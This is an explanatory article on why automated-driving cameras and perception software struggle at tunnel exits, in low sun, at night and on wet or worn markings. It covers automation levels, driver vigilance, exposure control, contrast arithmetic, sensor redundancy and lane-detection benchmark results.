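# Driving in tunnels, glare and other unfamiliar conditions: how perception fails and when drivers should pay closer attention

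## Unfamiliar driving conditions, and who is watching the road

Many cars on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches, using cameras and often radar to find the lane and the traffic ahead. Developers train the software that interprets the camera images on many pictures from recorded drives, in which people have marked the lanes, cars and pedestrians. They adjust the software until its output matches the marks. It tends to work well on roads that look like the recordings, but a tunnel entrance, low sun or worn lane markings may look quite different. People also see poorly in some of these conditions. The danger depends a good deal on who is responsible for noticing the problem.

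Suppose a car with partial automation (Level 2) is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, in full sun on a dry autumn afternoon. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any time. It is approaching a one-kilometre tunnel, which it will cross in 36 seconds. At the far end, the road points almost straight at the sun.

As a car approaches a tunnel, its camera's exposure, the amount of light it collects for each picture, is set for the bright road. The tunnel mouth therefore appears as a dark patch, and the lane lines just inside it may barely differ from the asphalt. The camera adjusts to the dark, so half a minute later the exit appears as a white patch. Then the sun shines into the lens, and polished asphalt can look as bright as the lane paint.

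The software relies only on these pictures and data from the other sensors. It computes a lane position many times a second, even when the pictures are poor, and steers by the result unless its makers built in a check on picture quality.

The driver's eyes have to adapt to the dark and then to daylight again, perhaps behind sunglasses. Unlike the camera, the driver also has to take over after half an hour in which the car has kept its lane without help. This means noticing that the car is drifting towards the tunnel wall, judging that the system is not about to correct this, and steering, possibly with nothing unusual on the display.

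### Outside the training data, or outside the design domain

An *out-of-distribution condition* is a situation that differs from the data on which developers trained a system, so that its tested accuracy no longer applies. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of picture appears in the data. Developers commonly test a network on pictures held back from the same collection, so the score measures its accuracy on that collection. According to *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023), a deep neural network is likely to be fairly accurate on data from the distribution it was trained on, but is usually much less accurate on other data.

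*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes "covariate shift", the form of the problem that matters most for light. In a covariate shift, the probability p(*x*) of meeting a given picture *x* changes, while p(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the correct label for that picture, stays the same. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A lane line is still a lane line after dark, but pictures of it differ in brightness and contrast from those in the training set.

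The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, light and weather conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The usual definition comes from standard J3016 of the engineering association SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Researchers still use it, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) does. The standard's examples range from a cruise control for access-controlled freeways in fair weather to a driverless vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Engineers often represent a domain as a tree, with general concepts at the top and more specific conditions on the branches. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses part of such a tree from the standard ISO 34503 and adds its own branches.

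So people define the domain in words, while the training distribution consists of camera images. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explicitly makes a conceptual distinction between a domain described by weather, road features and traffic and the distribution of the sensor data. The two may not match, and a public dataset gives an idea of how much they can differ.

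*BDD100K* (2018) is a large collection of driving images tagged by weather, scene and time of day. The counts below are for the 69,863 labelled training images in BDD100K and come from adding up the tables in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026). The categories overlap.

| Tag | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Night, all scenes | 27,971 | 40% |
| Highway at night | 7,025 | 10% |
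| Rain | 5,070 | 7% |
| Dawn or dusk | 5,027 | 7% |
| Fog | 130 | 0.2% |
| Tunnel | 129 | 0.2% |

A motorway tunnel on a dry day satisfies every word of "access-controlled freeways in fair weather". A system with that domain may therefore operate there, although only about one picture in 540 in a collection like this one shows a tunnel. (For 76 of the 129 tunnel pictures, the time of day is undefined.)

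Conditions can also be common in a training set but outside the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, only in daylight and at no more than 40 mph (California DMV, 2023). The permit excluded the same highways on a clear night, but highways at night make up a tenth of the BDD100K training pictures.

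The comparison is only an illustration, because BDD100K is a research collection and a carmaker's own recordings may hold far more tunnels. The network may also handle a rare condition well if it resembles a common one, as the inside of a well-lit tunnel may resemble a city street at night. But scarcity makes this harder to check, because testing the software requires pictures of the rare condition. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* leaves the tunnel scenes out of its comparisons and treats its fog data, 130 training and 13 validation images, as too sparse for anything beyond description.

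Hodge and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with road signs. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but appears in too few training pictures for the network to learn it reliably. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data because of the training settings the developers chose. The tunnel in the example drive would be like the rare European sign, and more recordings might fix the problem, but they can be hard to get. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an engineer gives the example of animals on the road. The domain may require such pictures, but a team still has to search its recordings for the few frames that contain an animal.

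### Who has to notice that the system sees badly

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels apply to features, not whole cars, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on one road and a Level 3 feature on another. In unfamiliar conditions, the important difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who must notice when the system detects its surroundings poorly.

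At Level 2, the driver must watch the road, supervise the system and decide whether conditions are suitable for using it. SAE International (2021) tells drivers in a chart, "You must constantly supervise these support features". This is difficult because the driver never sees the camera's picture and has to infer from the car's behaviour that the picture has deteriorated. At a tunnel mouth, the driver's own sight may be at its worst at the same moment.

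At Level 3, conditional automation, the car watches the road. The system drives within its design domain without human supervision, but it must detect when it is about to reach the limits of that domain and request a takeover in good time. The human has to be available and to respond. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines and comes to a short stretch where they are faded or obscured. The system continues for a while using a digital map, other sensors or the vehicle in front, and the lines reappear. Later they disappear for longer, and the system requests a takeover. Under the standard, a brief change like the first does not necessarily count as leaving the domain, and the system determines when a change is serious enough to require a takeover.

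At Level 4, the car must both detect a problem and respond to it, so anyone on board is a passenger. If nobody takes the wheel, the car brings itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, for instance by parking at the roadside.

Levels 3 and 4 therefore depend on *degradation detection*, software that assesses whether the sensors see well enough and, where a human is responsible, warns that person if they do not. Extra hardware helps. Mercedes-Benz lists lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a road wetness sensor in the wheel well among the additions it considers indispensable for Drive Pilot. But Hodge and colleagues warn that in a complex environment it is not simple to know when a system has left its domain, and checking the domain alone is not enough. In a motorway tunnel on a dry day, a car that checks only the time of day, the type of road and whether it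 is raining will detect no problem, even if its sensors see poorly.

Lane keeping assist detects lane markings by camera and steers to keep the car between them. SAE excludes it from the scheme because it intervenes momentarily instead of driving continuously, so the person at the wheel remains the driver in every respect.

The levels also describe the roles assigned to people rather than how people behave. Both SAE and ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the technically equivalent international text, make clear that a role is what the design expects of someone. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and the classification does not ensure that they pay attention.

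### Looking at the road and being ready to act

*Vigilance* is sustained readiness to notice and respond to rare events. Psychologists have studied it systematically since the Second World War, often in people who watch equipment for rare signals, such as air traffic controllers and quality inspectors. A driver supervising a Level 2 system at motorway speed has much the same job.

A dashboard camera can establish that a driver's eyes point at the road, but gaze direction alone does not establish that the driver has noticed the lane line fading. People can miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. A driver who has seen the line fade may still assume that the car will handle it, or may have both hands in their lap. SAE International points out that drivers sample the road in glances, and that monitoring it does not require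 looking at it continuously. A driver who checks the mirror just before the tunnel may be better prepared than one who has stared ahead for ten minutes thinking about work.

The standard also distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person can be receptive to a fire alarm, and so notice it, without monitoring it. At Level 3, the driver must be receptive to a request from the car and to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre. Level 2 requires monitoring, and the driver cannot count on an alarm.

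Merat (2019) proposes classifying drivers by whether they physically control the car and how closely they monitor the situation. A driver who does both is "in the loop". One who has handed over the controls but still monitors is "on the loop", which is where a Level 2 driver ought to be in the tunnel. A driver who has also stopped monitoring is "out of the loop", but may look much the same to an observer. The distinction matters for *takeover*, the driver's return to manual control, which either the car or the driver can initiate. At Level 2 the driver often has to initiate it, and a driver who is out of the loop sees little reason to.

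### The conditions

The situations that cause trouble differ in their physics, and some of them last only seconds.

- Tunnel entrances and exits: the light changes enormously within seconds, first one way and then the other.
- Low sun: direct light scatters in the lens, the windscreen and the eye, and veils whatever lies in that direction.
- Hard shadows: bridges, barriers and trees throw sharp edges across the road that can resemble a lane line or an obstacle.
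- Darkness: beyond the reach of the headlights there is little light to record, and painted lines depend on how well they send the beams back.
- Worn, wet or conflicting markings: paint fades, water covers it, or old lines from roadworks remain beside the new ones.
- Fog and dust: particles in the air scatter light, so that distant objects blend into their background.

The change of light at tunnel entrances and exits can also cause problems for small drones. *Autonomous Flights inside Narrow Tunnels* (2025) gives this change as a reason for using lidar-based cameras, since it can severely disrupt distance estimates from ordinary vision.

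Difficult conditions can also occur together, such as low sun at the tunnel exit in the example drive, or rain, darkness and worn road paint. Datasets record these combinations poorly. BDD100K gives each image one tag each for weather, scene and time of day, but doesn't record severity. An image tagged "clear" and "dawn or dusk" may have the sun in the middle of the frame or behind the car, and the tags don't distinguish between the two.

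### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can use the light on a road and the properties of a camera to calculate whether a painted line would be visible in the picture, but not whether software would detect it. To test detection, they run perception software on thousands of labelled images and compare its accuracy across conditions, though the software in these benchmarks is seldom the software in a car on sale. Road and track tests show how the whole system works in real cars, including the warnings it gives, but usually cover only a handful of models on particular days.

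Defect investigations and crash reports, such as the American road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility, can show that failures have happened on public roads. They rarely provide a failure rate, because hardly anyone knows how far similar cars drove in the same conditions without incident.

Some studies of drivers measure what people can see at a tunnel mouth or against the sun, and others measure how quickly people supervising automation notice that it has gone wrong. Many of these studies use simulators, where a crash injures no one. Regulations set out what a car must do at its limits, and owner's manuals set out what its maker expects of the driver, but the car and the driver may behave quite differently. Surveys can test whether drivers know about those limits, and training trials can test whether teaching drivers about them changes how they drive.

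## How light and paint change what a camera records

A lane line can vanish from a camera's picture before any neural network processes it. Scattered light may cover the line, the sensor may be unable to record it, or the camera's exposure may still be set for a different scene. Fairly simple arithmetic explains most of these failures. It applies to any camera, though the newest car cameras can handle more difficult lighting than the ordinary ones researchers tend to use.

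### From the road to a steering decision

Most of the light on a road comes from the sun by day and from street lamps and headlamps at night. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Moreau and Ibanez-Guzman, 2022) gives the range of dipped beams as about 60 metres, which a car at 100 km/h covers in just over two seconds. Dry asphalt scatters light in many directions, but a wet road reflects it like a mirror.

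The lens focuses this light onto the sensor, a grid of millions of tiny detectors, one for each pixel. How much light a detector receives depends on the *luminance* of the matching spot in the scene, which is the light that a surface sends towards the camera, measured in candela per square metre (cd/m²). Exposure control then determines how bright the picture becomes. It sets the exposure time, during which the sensor collects light, and the gain, by which the electronics amplify the signal. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, write the brightness of a pixel as

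*I* = *E* · *G* · *φ*

where *E* is the exposure time, *G* the gain and *φ* the light arriving at the pixel. The scale has an upper end. In an 8-bit picture the values run from 0 to 255, and a spot that ought to get 300 or 300,000 gets 255 in either case.

Each detector usually measures only red, green or blue, so an image processor next fills in the missing colours and adjusts the brightness. The neural network works from this picture, and the car steers and brakes according to the network's output.

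Later processing cannot recover information lost early in this sequence. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection and Matching* (Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021) reports that a brightness correction applied to images from tunnel drives did not restore overexposed detail. Feeding the network the sensor's raw counts, which is roughly what Tesla's "photon-counting" claim refers to, avoids losses in the image processor but not the loss of detail where the sensor has reached its maximum.

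### A million to one

*Dynamic range* is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record in one image. Engineers usually give it in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 · log₁₀(*L*max / *L*min)

Each tenfold increase in a camera's dynamic range adds 20 dB, and each doubling adds about 6 dB. People also use decibels for the range of light in a scene, so the two are easy to compare.

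| Brightest to darkest | Decibels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 1 | 48 | An 8-bit picture |
| 2,700 to 1 | 69 | Light outside and inside one tunnel |
| 4,096 to 1 | 72 | A 12-bit camera |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 120 | The extreme change reported for tunnels |

Papers on the subject often cite 120 dB for the change in light that a car may meet as it leaves a tunnel. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) gives the change as more than 120 dB within a second, while Tomasi and colleagues write "up to 120 dB". Since 120 / 20 = 6, 120 dB is a ratio of 10⁶, or a million to one.

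An ordinary tunnel may be less extreme. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026) reports light meter readings of about 30 lux inside a tunnel under a road and 80,000 lux outside, which is the 69 dB in the table. But lux measures the light falling on surfaces, and a camera records the light coming off them. If a white van outside reflects 80% of the light and dark asphalt inside reflects 5%, the ratio is 16 times larger, or about 93 dB. The range is larger still if the sun or its reflection in a windscreen is in the frame.

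On paper, good car cameras can already handle this range of brightness. Li and colleagues report a dynamic range of 120 dB for the leading automotive sensors of 2022. But such sensors often reach that figure by combining several exposures, and when the car moves between exposures, the combined picture can contain ghost edges. The image processor must also compress the range into far fewer brightness levels, which may reduce the contrast of a faint lane line. Li and colleagues still list oversaturated images among the unsolved problems. Results from an 8-bit research camera probably overstate the trouble a new car has at a tunnel exit, but it is hard to tell by how much.

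### The delay at the tunnel exit

Most exposure control is reactive, meaning it corrects the next picture based on the last one. If it needs ten frames to recover at a tunnel exit, for example, recovery takes 0.33 seconds at 30 frames a second. A car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time.

Ten frames is plausible. A simple exposure control, which Yan and colleagues use as a baseline, multiplies the exposure by 0.5 × 255 / (mean pixel value) to move the average towards the middle of the scale. When the picture is completely white, the mean is 255, so the control can only halve the exposure with each frame, however bright the scene is. Going from 30 to 80,000 lux requires reducing the exposure by a factor of about 2,700, which takes eleven halvings and a small correction.

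The same rule works much faster at the entrance. A nearly black picture with a mean of 2 gives a factor of 64, so the control may catch up in two or three frames if the exposure time and gain have room to rise. Real cameras differ from this sketch because the bright exit grows in the picture as the car approaches, so the control starts to adjust early. Manufacturers also don't publish their exact methods.

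Still, in these tests, tunnel exits were harder for cameras than entrances. Tomasi and colleagues found that every tracking failure with a camera's built-in control came from overexposed images on the way out of a tunnel. In the 2026 experiment, Gamache and colleagues tested only the exit because the change in light at the entrance was too gradual to disturb any of their exposure methods. Human eyes have more trouble at entrances because they adapt more slowly to darkness than to light.

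### Green lights that the software read as red

Exposure control can also cause an error even when it works as intended. Burnett, Qian and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *Zeus*. In June 2019 a student team from the University of Toronto entered Zeus, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, in a self-driving competition at MCity, a mock town for testing such cars at the University of Michigan. One course led through a tunnel only 10 metres long, with traffic lights beyond it.

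Before Zeus entered the tunnel, its software correctly classified the traffic lights beyond the exit as green. Inside the tunnel, the exposure control brightened the picture to suit the dark surroundings, which overexposed the area beyond the exit. The software then classified the lights as red, and the car slowed down unnecessarily.

This happens because such a control responds to the brightness of the whole picture, most of which was tunnel wall. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) reports the same effect with an in-car camera that measured the driver's heart rate from the face. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the frame, so the control lengthened the exposure until the face was white.

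Slowing for a green light is a fairly harmless mistake on a closed course, and Zeus went on to win the competition. It would be riskier on a motorway with traffic close behind, and reading a red light as green would be worse anywhere. One incident on a student car with 2019 hardware is little evidence about cars on sale, but it is unusually well documented because the team published pictures from before and inside the tunnel with the software's output for each.

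Burnett and colleagues suggest cameras with a better dynamic range, several cameras with different exposures, or a map that marks where the car should change the exposure. The map would deal with the delay directly, because the car would begin to darken the picture before it reached the exit.

### Cameras that adjust in advance

Tomasi and colleagues trained a neural network to anticipate in this way from images. After each picture, the network received the last three pictures with their exposure times and gains, and computed the settings for the next one. To train it, they drove with two identical cameras side by side and gave the second one slightly altered settings. They then searched up to four frames ahead for the settings that had produced the most points, such as corners and edges, that software could find again in the following frame, and used those settings as training targets. The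 network soon overexposed the sky to show the road better, since the sky contains little that helps a car find its position.

The researchers tested the learned control with ORB-SLAM2, a program that works out a camera's movement from such points. The program kept track on all eight drives with the learned control and on none with the built-in one. However, six of the drives followed a route in London, Ontario, that had also supplied training data, and only two went through a tunnel in Toronto that was new to the network.

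In a larger 2025 benchmark by Gamache and colleagues, the classical automatic method instead did best of eight control methods. They carried cameras on a backpack along 59 routes, mostly through forest, and recorded each scene at six exposure times. From these recordings they could compute what a camera would have captured at almost any exposure, which let them test all eight methods on identical scenes. The two results may not conflict, though, because a reactive control has plenty of time to adjust when the camera moves through a forest at walking pace.

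The team's 2026 experiment supports this explanation. It used bracketing, in which the camera cycles through dark, medium and bright exposures so that at least one picture should be usable however the light changes. The researchers mounted the cameras on a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car, which left the tunnel at 4.3 metres per second. The cameras took only four pictures a second, so the car moved as far between pictures as a full-size car at 115 km/h does with a camera taking 30 pictures a second.

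With ordinary automatic exposure, the pictures at the exit turned almost entirely white, and the software found almost no reliable matches between them for about a second. The position error averaged 4.97 metres over stretches of 5 metres. Bracketing the exposure reduced it to 1.10 metres. The two methods performed about equally well at lower simulated speeds.

An error of 1.10 metres in 5 is still far too large for keeping a lane. But Gamache and colleagues deliberately left out motion sensors and any assumption that the car keeps moving, both of which would help a real car keep estimating its position while the picture is white. Their software also ran after the drive and was too slow for use on the road.

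*JOCA*, published in December 2025, goes further and designs the camera together with its exposure control. A longer exposure reduces noise but adds blur, because a car at 100 km/h moves 2.8 centimetres every millisecond. Larger pixels collect more light in a short time, but fewer fit on the sensor, so distant objects lose detail. Yan and colleagues tested 350 camera designs, keeping and varying the better ones, while training the exposure network and the object detector.

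They scored the results by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. On images from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded driving, the joint design reached 0.331, a modest gain over the best alternative's 0.316. The gain was larger with four times the motion blur, at 0.317 against 0.272. The researchers added the noise and blur to existing pictures by computer, and no one built the winning camera. For an abrupt change of light like that at a tunnel, Yan and colleagues offer only example pictures. In these, the average-based control saturated when going from dark to bright, and the learned control did not.

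These experiments explain how a camera fails at a tunnel exit, but they don't measure how often it fails. The researchers chose tunnels, speeds and frame rates that would provoke the failure, and none of the experiments tested a camera from a production car.

### The contrast between paint and road

A well-exposed picture can still hide a lane line if the paint is hardly brighter than the road. *Contrast* is the difference in luminance between an object and its background, relative to their brightness, and researchers use two formulas for it. With *L*m for the luminance of the marking and *L*r for that of the road:

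Weber contrast = (*L*m − *L*r) / *L*r

Michelson contrast = (*L*m − *L*r) / (*L*m + *L*r)

A marking of 180 cd/m² on a road of 100 cd/m² has a Weber contrast of 80 / 100 = 0.8 and a Michelson contrast of 80 / 280, or about 0.29, so a threshold set for one formula does not apply to the other. Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025), in *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, use Weber's formula for their measurements on a German motorway. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, prefer Michelson's because Weber contrast grows without limit as the road approaches black, whereas Michelson contrast never exceeds 1.

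If scattered light from a low sun adds 60 cd/m² to the whole picture, the marking appears as 240 cd/m² and the road as 160. The difference is still 80, but the Weber contrast falls to 80 / 160 = 0.5. Adding 700 cd/m² instead would reduce it to 0.1.

Exposure control cannot undo this, because it multiplies the marking and the road by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Software could subtract an even veil, but real veils are uneven. The extra light also adds noise and pushes pixel values closer to their maximum of 255. Once the marking and the road both reach that value, there is no contrast between them.

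Low sun can also hide a painted line without any scatter in the lens. Polished or wet asphalt reflects sunlight towards a car driving into the sun, so the road gains more luminance than the rougher paint. If the road in the example gained 80 cd/m² and the paint gained nothing, the line would be invisible. With slightly more sun, it would reappear as a dark line on a bright road. Certad and colleagues treat this reversed contrast as equally useful because they assume software can still find the edge, but a network trained on bright lines on dark roads may not find it.

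Software can look for glare in camera images. *Robust Glare Detection* (2021) describes glare as areas of a picture with high intensity, weak colour and low contrast, and combines these three properties into a map of where it probably is. Level 3 and 4 driving systems depend on detecting when their perception is degraded, and such a map could help. But a white lorry close ahead has much the same properties, so a warning based on them alone would often be false.

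### Shadows, water, old lines and flickering lamps

A shadow dims paint and road equally, so it barely changes the contrast between them, but its edge can be mistaken for a lane line. Suppose sunlit asphalt has a luminance of 2,000 cd/m² and its paint 3,600, and a barrier's shadow cuts both to a tenth. The line has a Weber contrast of 0.8 in both sun and shade, but the boundary between sunlit and shaded asphalt has a contrast of 9. The shaded paint, at 360 cd/m², is also much darker than the sunlit road. Software that looked only for strong edges or bright stripes would detect the shadow instead of the line. Neural networks also use shape and surroundings, so a ragged tree shadow may cause them little difficulty. A long barrier's shadow may be harder to distinguish because it is as straight as a lane line and often parallel to it.

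At night, a driver or camera depends largely on a marking's *retroreflectivity*, how strongly it sends headlight beams back towards the vehicle. Small glass or ceramic beads in the marking's surface send the light back. When water covers the beads, much of the light bounces forward, away from the car. The wet road also reflects street lamps, signs and oncoming headlights as bright streaks that can resemble lines. Structured markings, with raised parts that let water drain, reduce the problem. Certad and colleagues, two of whom work for a maker of marking materials, measured the Michelson contrast of flat lines by day on an Austrian test track. It fell from 0.25 on a dry road to 0.06 under artificial rain. The researchers found no minimum contrast for reliable detection, because the software also relied on edges and other features of the road.

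Biermeier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They photographed nine 100-metre stretches of motorway under overcast skies and at night, on dry, moist and wet surfaces, and compared the pictures with standard measurements of the paint. Retroreflectivity predicted fairly consistently how well a line stood out in night pictures. The standard daytime measurement, of how a line looks in diffuse light, did not predict how well it stood out in daytime pictures. A road authority can therefore keep its paint up to standard without knowing how clearly a camera records it by day.

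Roadworks can cause errors even when every line is clearly visible. German work zones use temporary yellow lines, which override the white ones that often remain beside them. In a greyscale picture, the yellow may look fainter than the white, and Biermeier and colleagues had to process the yellow lines separately by colour. Contrast alone can't determine which line applies. Unless the network has learned from training pictures of roadworks that yellow overrides white, the car may follow the old lane.

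Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice, which causes trouble for cameras. Suppose a lamp in a traffic light or speed sign flashes 100 times a second and is lit for a quarter of the time, 2.5 milliseconds in every 10. In bright daylight the camera may expose for only 1 millisecond. If the timing is random, 65% of the pictures fall entirely within the dark phase and show the lamp as off. When the flashing rate is close to a multiple of the frame rate, the lamp can look dark for many frames in a row. A longer exposure captures the light but may overexpose a sunlit road.

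### Why a network can be wrong and confident

It would help if the network's confidence dropped when the picture was poor. Often it does not, and the reason lies in how a classifier turns its internal scores into percentages. For each class *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes that the developers defined. The results always add up to 100%. Suppose that a traffic-light network can answer only red, amber or green, and that a white blob in an overexposed picture happens to produce scores of 4, 0 and 1. The formula gives red about 94%. This means that red fits the blob much better than amber or green does. It doesn't mean that the blob looks much like a red light, because there is no fourth answer for "none of these" and the percentages have to go somewhere.

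Unfamiliar pictures can also produce unusually large scores. If a very bright picture doubled the scores to 8, 0 and 2, the confidence would rise to 99.7%, even though the picture contained no more evidence. Training does little to prevent this, because it rewards the network for high confidence in correct answers on the training pictures and doesn't limit its confidence on pictures unlike them. Developers can adjust the percentages afterwards so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but an adjustment based on familiar pictures may not be accurate in a tunnel.

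According to Burnett and colleagues, Zeus's detector had no defined behaviour for traffic lights that were off, so it could give any answer for a flashing red light, which is off half the time. The team worked around this by treating flashing lights as steady red ones with a five-second limit.

Many systems combine results from several frames to remove stray errors. This works well when the errors are independent, such as when a passing reflection spoils one frame. At a tunnel exit, ten frames in a row may have the same fault. If the network produces the same wrong result for all ten, combining them increases the system's confidence in that result.

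### Radar, lidar and satellite positioning in a tunnel

Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or laser light, so the change from dark to bright hardly affects them. Gamache and colleagues therefore used lidar and motion sensors to establish their small car's true position while the cameras failed. Lidar can also detect lane lines, because paint returns more of the beam than asphalt does. Biermeier and colleagues found that the paint's retroreflectivity predicted its contrast in lidar data when the road was dry or moist.

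Tunnels cause other problems for radar and lidar, however. Radar waves bounce off the walls and ceiling, and an echo that returns indirectly can appear as a vehicle where there is none. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a ventilation fan or sign above the road may look like a stationary obstacle on it. Lidar measures the walls precisely, but the walls of a long, smooth tunnel look the same all the way along, so a car can use lidar to work out its distance from each wall much better than how far it has travelled.

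Satellite positioning loses its signal under a hill or a thick roof. The Zeus team expected the position that the car computed from satellites and motion sensors to jump in the 10-metre tunnel at MCity, but it did not. In a kilometre-long tunnel, the car has to add up its own movements from wheel and motion sensors, and small errors grow. A 1% error in distance puts its estimated position 10 metres off at the far end, and a constant heading error of only 0.1 degrees puts it 1.7 metres to one side, about half the width of a lane. The car therefore still needs cameras or lidar to stay in lane. At 100 km/h, a 10-metre error would also mistime the map-based exposure change that the Zeus team proposed by 0.36 seconds, about as long as the delay that the map was supposed to remove.

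Adding other kinds of sensors helps because they fail for different reasons. Li and colleagues describe cameras as better at recognising objects, and lidar and radar as better at locating them. A thermal camera, which records heat, needs no outside light and can pick out a pedestrian or an animal in the dark. But none of these can replace an ordinary camera for reading the colour of a traffic light. Radar can't detect a painted line, and a thermal camera can barely detect one that is as warm as the road.

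The usual argument for redundancy also depends on sensors failing independently. If a camera and a lidar each miss a line 1% of the time, independently, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If half of the lidar's failures come from wet roads that also make the camera miss the line, both miss it at least once in 200 times, which is 50 times as often.

Finally, the software must handle disagreements between sensors. Suppose the radar reports an obstacle at a tunnel exit, where the camera's picture is white. If the software acts on the radar reading alone, the car may brake hard for a sign above the road. If it waits for the camera to confirm the obstacle, the car travels another 9 metres towards what may be a stationary lorry.

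## Tests of perception software on recorded images

Researchers measure how much accuracy a network loses in changed conditions by training it on one set of labelled images, testing it on another and comparing the result with its score on familiar images. If a lane detector finds 95% of the lines on sunny roads and 70% at night, the loss is 25 percentage points. Night images are probably just harder if the training set included plenty of them. If it included none, part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, and more training images might recover that part.

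### Lane lines at night, in glare and without paint

CULane is one of the largest public collections of lane images. To build it, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017, *Spatial As Deep*) mounted cameras on six cars in Beijing, recorded more than 55 hours of driving and extracted 133,235 frames. They used 88,880 frames for training and 34,680 for testing, and sorted the test frames into a normal class and eight difficult ones. People marked the lanes, using the surroundings to judge their position where the paint had worn away or a vehicle hid it.

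The benchmark treats every lane line as a stripe 30 pixels wide. A detected line counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the marked line divided by the area the two cover together, exceeds 0.5. For two parallel stripes, this allows a sideways error of just under 10 pixels, since (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. The final score combines precision, the share of detected lines that are correct, with recall, the share of marked lines that the software found:

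F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the images contain 100 marked lines and the software draws 90, of which 76 are correct, its precision is 84%, its recall is 76% and its F1 score is 80%.

For each condition, the table compares the result of Pan and colleagues' 2017 network with the best result from the new models in three papers: *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025), *PoseDriver* (2026) and *GFSR* (2026).

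| Condition | F1 in 2017 (%) | Best new model, 2025–26 (%) | Source of the newer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.3 | *GFSR* |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 84.2 | *GFSR* |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.9 | Zhou and Shao |
| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 76.0 | *GFSR* |
| No visible line | 43.4 | 58.3 | *PoseDriver* |
| All test images | 71.6 | 81.5 | *GFSR* |

In 2017, shadows lowered the score by 24 points compared with normal images, but they now lower it by 10. The gap at night has shrunk less, from 24 points to 17. Roads without visible lines remain the hardest class, partly because the software has to infer where a line would be.

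Most of this progress is a few years old. CLRerNet, a model from 2024, scores 81.4 overall in the comparison in *PoseDriver*. In dazzling light, BSNet, a model from 2023, scores 76.7, still slightly above the results in all three newer papers. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (August 2026) reported raising an existing detector's overall score from 78.95 to 79.09.

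The scores also depend on how much error the benchmark tolerates. The best model's score in *GFSR* falls from 81.5 to 65.0 when the required IoU rises to 0.75, which allows an error of about 4 pixels, and to 24.7 at an IoU of 0.9. Lane keeping doesn't need that much precision close to the car, where a few pixels correspond to a few centimetres of road, but the same pixel error covers a much larger distance far ahead.

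CULane tests difficult conditions more than unfamiliar ones, because its training and test frames come from the same collection. That collection is also less varied than its size suggests. When *GFSR* removed near-identical frames from the training set, 55,698 of the 88,880 were left. The software might do worse than the table shows in a car with a different camera in a different country.

Larger networks may narrow the gap at night. On OpenLane, another collection of lane images, the largest model in *PoseDriver* scored 71.5 overall, 69.2 at night and 63.9 in extreme weather. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 63.4, 57.3 and 55.1, so the night gap shrank from 6 points to 2. But the new model has about 220 million adjustable values, more than four times as many as the earlier one, and a car's computer has to process every picture in a fraction of a second. (OpenLane requires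 an IoU of only 0.3 here, so its scores aren't comparable with CULane's.)

### Training in clear weather, testing in fog and darkness

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) tested unfamiliarity more directly with ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. They collected 4,006 images in Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. They also drove every route by day in clear weather and used satellite positions to match each difficult image with a clear one of the same place. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, so the scores don't represent an average drive in fog.

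The task is semantic segmentation, in which the software assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. The usual score, mean IoU, measures how much the software's output overlaps with the label for each class, averaged over 19 classes. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image. Annotators first labelled whatever they could recognise in the difficult picture, then used the clear picture and the video to complete or correct the labels.

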